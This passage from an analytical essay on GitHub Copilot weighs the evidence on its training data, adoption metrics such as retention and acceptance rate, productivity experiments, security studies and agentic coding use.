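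Training data changes the model's parameters once, for everybody, whereas a prompt affects only a single completion. A model trained on diffs may have learned how programmers usually revise code, but it has no information about what a particular developer changed ten minutes ago unless that is in the prompt. Thakkar lists the kinds of material the extension could put in the prompt: text before and after the cursor, similar files, imported files, and markers for the path and language. The list doesn't include diffs, so Graveley was almost certainly talking about training.

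Salva's account of where the training data came from leaves the source of the diffs unclear. According to Salva, GitHub's infrastructure team noticed a flood of requests to copy repositories, wondered whether it was an attack, and discovered that OpenAI was collecting code. GitHub then offered OpenAI a snapshot of public code made for its Arctic Code Vault, an archive meant to last for centuries. A full copy of a repository normally includes its history, and so its diffs, but a snapshot normally shows only the files at one moment. If both Salva and Graveley are right, the diffs came from OpenAI's own copying or from a later batch of data.

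### Four months or twelve

Friedman remembers four or five months of tinkering before the typical new user loved Copilot and kept it on. Graveley remembers about twelve months, but he is counting from the first weak model to GitHub's release of Copilot.

Rothenberg's job interview helps date the change to ghost text. Speaking a couple of months after GitHub's March 2023 announcements, Rothenberg had been on the team for about two and a half years, which puts the interview around late 2020. If the web page with the submit button was the best demo available then, ghost text arrived in the first half of 2021 or just before. Friedman's months of exploration would have started in the autumn of 2020, after the first models arrived. These dates are rough, because people sometimes show old demos at interviews.

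Salva's dates are harder to accept. In September 2022, Salva said the team had settled on the present design 14 to 16 months earlier, between May and July 2021, and agreed with the host that the whole project was about a year and a half old. That conflicts with Friedman's launch-day post, which already described a year of work. Salva was probably counting from when the researchers had something to hand over to a product team, because Salva's own role grew only then. Salva also put the Arctic Code Vault in Finland, but it is in Svalbard, Norway.

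Friedman and Rodriguez also disagree about what the team tried first. Friedman says it was the chatbot, while Rodriguez says that GitHub began with pull requests, the pages where developers propose and review changes, and that it "was not good in there". Friedman is the better witness because he commissioned the prototypes, whereas Rodriguez took over Copilot only in January 2023. Graveley mentions neither attempt and begins with a model that could occasionally write a function, which is roughly where the second prototype appears in Friedman's account.

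## What measurements of use show

Hundreds of GitHub engineers tried Copilot before its launch, and Friedman told Patel that more than 60% of those who installed it were still using it 30 days later. He also said that "40 something percent" disabled it. The two figures add up to slightly more than 100%, so he was probably rounding.

This kind of retention figure covers only people who chose to install the product. Suppose 1,000 engineers could have installed Copilot, 400 did, and 240 of those still used it after a month. Retention is 60%, but only 24% of the engineers are using the tool. Early users also tend to be curious about a product, and these worked for the company that made it. Still, Copilot shows programmers grey text all day and is easy to switch off, so 60% retention is good evidence that many of them liked it, though weak evidence that they got more done.

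In AI Engineer's *Copilots Everywhere* (2024), Thomas Dohmke, who succeeded Friedman as chief executive, recalls that the internal trial also produced a net promoter score of about 72 or 73. This is the percentage of people who rate their willingness to recommend a product at 9 or 10 out of 10, minus the percentage who rate it from 0 to 6. If the 40% who disabled Copilot had all rated it from 0 to 6, the score could not have exceeded 60 − 40 = 20. The survey probably reached mostly people who had kept Copilot, though many of those who disabled it may still have thought well of it.

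### The share of code

After the preview launched in 2021, GitHub's usage data showed Copilot writing about 25% of the code in files where it was enabled. Dohmke didn't believe this and asked the team to check, and they confirmed it. The Lenny's Podcast episode *Ryan Salva on GitHub Copilot* gives a figure of about 40% for Python in 2022, among developers who use the tool. Rodriguez gave 46% in 2023 and described this as "really just tab, tab", meaning accepted completions. By 2024 Dohmke put the share at about half.

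All these percentages leave out people who don't use Copilot, so they can rise when people stop using it. If two developers write equal amounts of code, one with 40% from Copilot and the other with 10%, the combined share is 25%. If the second developer then stops using Copilot, the share rises to 40%, although Copilot is writing less code than before.

The share of code Copilot writes is also a poor measure of its share of the work. By that measure, twenty lines of boilerplate count for more than a six-character fix to a difficult condition. Heavy users are also an especially self-selected group. According to Antoine Buteau's paraphrase of the 2023 No Priors interview, Graveley said that Copilot already wrote an unusually high share of the code for some of them, but he found it hard to imagine agents writing almost all of it.

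### Acceptance rate

GitHub, not Graveley, documents the acceptance rate, which is the share of displayed completions that developers accept. In the Chroma interview, Graveley measures progress by the offline test.

GitHub's main study of Copilot is *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022). The researchers emailed a survey to 17,420 users of the free preview who had agreed to receive messages, and matched responses from 2,047 of them (about 12%) to four weeks of usage data. Respondents rated their agreement with twelve statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the answers into a productivity score.

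The usage data also show what happened to completions after people accepted them:

| Stage | Average per developer, four weeks | Share of completions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | 1,872 | 100% |
| Accepted | 504 | 27% |
| Mostly unchanged ten minutes later | 382 | 20% |
| Entirely unchanged ten minutes later | 241 | 13% |

The 27% is far below the 60 to 70% that Graveley remembers from the offline test, but the two are compatible. The test measures whether the model can write a function that somebody wants. In the editor, completions appear without being requested, and a developer may ignore good code because they had something else in mind.

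Of all the usage measurements, acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with the productivity score, at 0.24. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 would mean no such relationship. Squaring 0.24 gives about 0.06, so acceptance rate accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in developers' scores. Another way to see the size of this is to pick two developers at random. If both measures follow bell curves, the developer with the higher acceptance rate also has the higher productivity score with probability

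1/2 + arcsin(0.24)/π ≈ 58%.

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The calculation included 1,780 developers, so the relationship is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a manager who used acceptance rates to identify productive programmers would be wrong almost as often as right.

The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. Someone who already likes Copilot may press tab more readily and give more favorable survey answers. The score measures how productive people feel, but a heading in GitHub's *Research* (2022), an article about this work for a general audience, says that using Copilot "correlates with improved developer productivity", without the word "perceived". Ziegler and colleagues are more careful, and cite a small earlier experiment in which developers praised Copilot but finished their tasks no faster.

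The share of accepted completions still unchanged after ten minutes had zero correlation with the productivity score. The researchers had expected completions that survived in the code to predict satisfaction better than completions that people merely accepted. They explain the result by saying that a rough draft can be more useful than a perfect but obvious line. This is plausible and fits Graveley's view that people work by reacting to proposals.

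Ziegler and colleagues recommend using acceptance rate to compare small changes to a model. This assumes that a measure that distinguishes satisfied users from dissatisfied ones can also distinguish a good model from a bad one. Their study couldn't test that assumption, because it compared users who all had the same model.

Acceptance also varies by user. Among American users it was 21.2% in working hours and 23.5% at weekends, mostly because different people were programming. Dohmke says in McKinsey's *Thomas Dohmke on improving engineering experience using generative AI* that less experienced developers accept more suggestions. They may get more help from Copilot, or they may be worse at spotting its mistakes. In *Sea Change in Software Development*, Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards (2023) found an acceptance rate of about 30% among roughly 935,000 users. They argue for the first explanation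 because they found the largest productivity benefit among less experienced developers.

### How a better rate can mean less help

Suppose one version of Copilot shows 100 completions of ten characters each and developers accept 40, for a total of 400 characters. Another version shows 100 completions of sixty characters each and developers accept 25, for a total of 1,500. The first version has a higher acceptance rate, but developers get almost four times as much code from the second.

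There is some evidence of this pattern in real use. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (2025) describes a business-data company where more than 400 developers use Copilot. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) reports that the company's developers accepted 33% of suggestions but only 20% of lines. If both rates cover the same suggestions, the accepted ones were on average about half as long as the rejected ones. A team that cared only about the percentage of suggestions accepted would be tempted to make suggestions shorter.

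Ziegler and colleagues describe an even simpler trick for raising the acceptance rate, which is to cut each completion in half and offer the second half once the developer has accepted the first. If developers accept 27 of 100 completions and reject 73, then after the split they accept 54 halves and still reject 73, so the acceptance rate rises from 27% to 54/127, or 43%. They end up with the same code but have to press tab twice as often.

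GitHub has since acknowledged that it optimized the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, and that this could favour "a high volume of simple and short suggestions". It now also judges its new custom completion model by how many characters developers accept and then leave in the code. Compared with its predecessor, the new model delivers 20% more of these characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate, with 35% lower latency. If both gains are relative and the number of completions shown stayed the same, each accepted completion leaves about 7% more text in the code on average (1.20/1.12 ≈ 1.07). Most of the increase in retained characters would then come from developers accepting completions more often.

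Counting characters has the opposite weakness, because it rewards padding. During training, an early version of GitHub's model learned to write longer completions with too many comments, and the team had to add penalties to stop it. GitHub now tracks several measures and releases a model only when live comparisons show significant gains. Rodriguez had already warned that a change can pass offline tests and then do badly in production.

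### Speed and output

To test whether Copilot makes programmers faster, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues recruited 95 freelance programmers and chose at random who would get it (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). They asked both groups to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. The group with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the group without it took 161, a reduction of 56%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89%, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

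The experiment took place in 2022, when Copilot was purely a completion tool, so it directly tested the product that Graveley helped build. But the task was close to ideal for a code model, because a basic web server is short and self-contained, and public code has thousands of examples. Several of the researchers also worked for Microsoft or GitHub.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combines three field experiments on developers doing their ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Each experiment gave randomly chosen developers access to a completion tool. Across 4,867 developers, using the tool raised completed pull requests by 26%. The standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more.

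This is the best evidence that code completion raised output. Access was assigned at random, which deals with the self-selection that distorts the retention and share-of-code figures, and the developers were doing their normal jobs. The main weakness is the use of pull requests as the measure, since developers can complete more of them by making them smaller. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* reports that Accenture also saw a 15% rise in its pull request merge rate, which at least suggests that reviewers weren't rejecting the extra work.

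METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got a very different result in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

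The developers mostly used Cursor, a rival editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The study tested chat and early agents, so it can't overturn the results on code completion. But it weakens the case for relying on surveys like GitHub's, because these developers were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. They also accepted just under 44% of what the AI generated, well above the 27% in GitHub's study. The two rates count different things, but people can clearly accept a lot of code and still lose time reading and fixing it.

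METR began a second experiment with newer tools and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the estimates unreliable because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. If AI helps most with those tasks, the true speedup is larger, and self-selection has this time biased the result against the tool. The developers' reluctance to do those tasks without AI also suggests that they will keep using it.

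### Security

A completion can pass its tests and please the developer but still contain a security flaw. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), soon after the preview, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues had Copilot complete 89 programming scenarios in which a well-known kind of vulnerability could easily arise. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. That is a bad result, but the scenarios were chosen for their risk, so it doesn't measure how often Copilot's output is vulnerable in general. The study also had no developers to reject flawed completions.

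*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2023) studied 58 students writing a shopping-list program in C, a language in which memory errors are easy to make. Some of them had completions from a Codex model. Those students produced severe security bugs at a rate at most about 10% higher than the others. Students also make many of these mistakes without help, so the comparison group is important.

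*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) reported worse results. Some of its 47 participants could send requests to a larger Codex model in a separate panel. They wrote less secure code than those without the assistant and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The interface was closer to chat than to ghost text, so *Lost at C* is better evidence about Copilot as Graveley's team designed it.

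To study code that developers had definitely kept, Fu, Liang and colleagues searched public GitHub projects for snippets that their owners had labelled as AI-generated, mostly by Copilot. In *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, they report weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python snippets and 24.2% of the JavaScript ones. They had no matching sample of human code, and people who label their snippets may be unusual. But the result is enough to show that acceptance can't be treated as a security check. All four studies concern completion or early chat, and none tests an agent that can run a security scanner and repair its own code.

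### Copilot as an agent

By 2026 many people used Copilot as an agent. The developer describes a task, and the software calls a model repeatedly, reading files, editing them and running commands between calls. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examines this use with Microsoft data on 3.2 million users in the United States during one week in June. The sample has 13.5 million sessions, 95 million user requests and 761 million model calls.

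The 95 million user requests led to 761 million calls. Only the first call after each request comes directly from the user, so the agent itself initiated about 87% of the calls. The median request kept the agent busy for 63 seconds, whereas a completion had to appear within a fraction of a second. The median call produced 247 tokens from an input of 68,000, which is some forty times as much text as the 6,000 characters available to the original Copilot.

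Reading files made up 35% of the agent's tool calls. The five main editing tools made up about 19%, or roughly 1.6 edits per request. About 9% of requests involved repeated failures and retries, typically with 36 model calls each.

Counting accepted suggestions makes little sense for agents. With ghost text, a developer saw one proposal and accepted or rejected it before anything entered the file. An agent may write a function, find that the build fails and rewrite it twice before the developer looks. Counting three accepted edits would credit the agent for its two failed attempts. A single verdict on the finished task makes more sense but is very coarse, since a developer might keep nine changed files and discard the tenth.

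Liu and colleagues didn't measure acceptance of either kind. To protect privacy, they collected no prompts, code or model output, and they list the lack of "quality signals" as a limitation. Their data show that people use the agent on an enormous scale, but not how much of its work anyone kept. The data also cover only one week, which is too short to calculate the 30-day retention that impressed Friedman.

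Retained code and the share of pull requests that a project merges still make sense as measures for agents. Both are easier to study with agents because their work is often labelled with their names. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) used these traces in *Agentic Much?* to estimate that between 22% and 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents, and found that agent-assisted commits were larger than purely human ones. Larger changes take longer to review, so deciding to merge one is more demanding than pressing tab to accept a suggestion.

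*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) covers 25,264 pull requests by agents in 2,361 popular repositories, but the median repository had only one or two in three months. An average across all the pull requests, such as the overall merge rate, would therefore mostly describe the few projects that use agents heavily. Those projects are also the most likely to have found that agents work for them.
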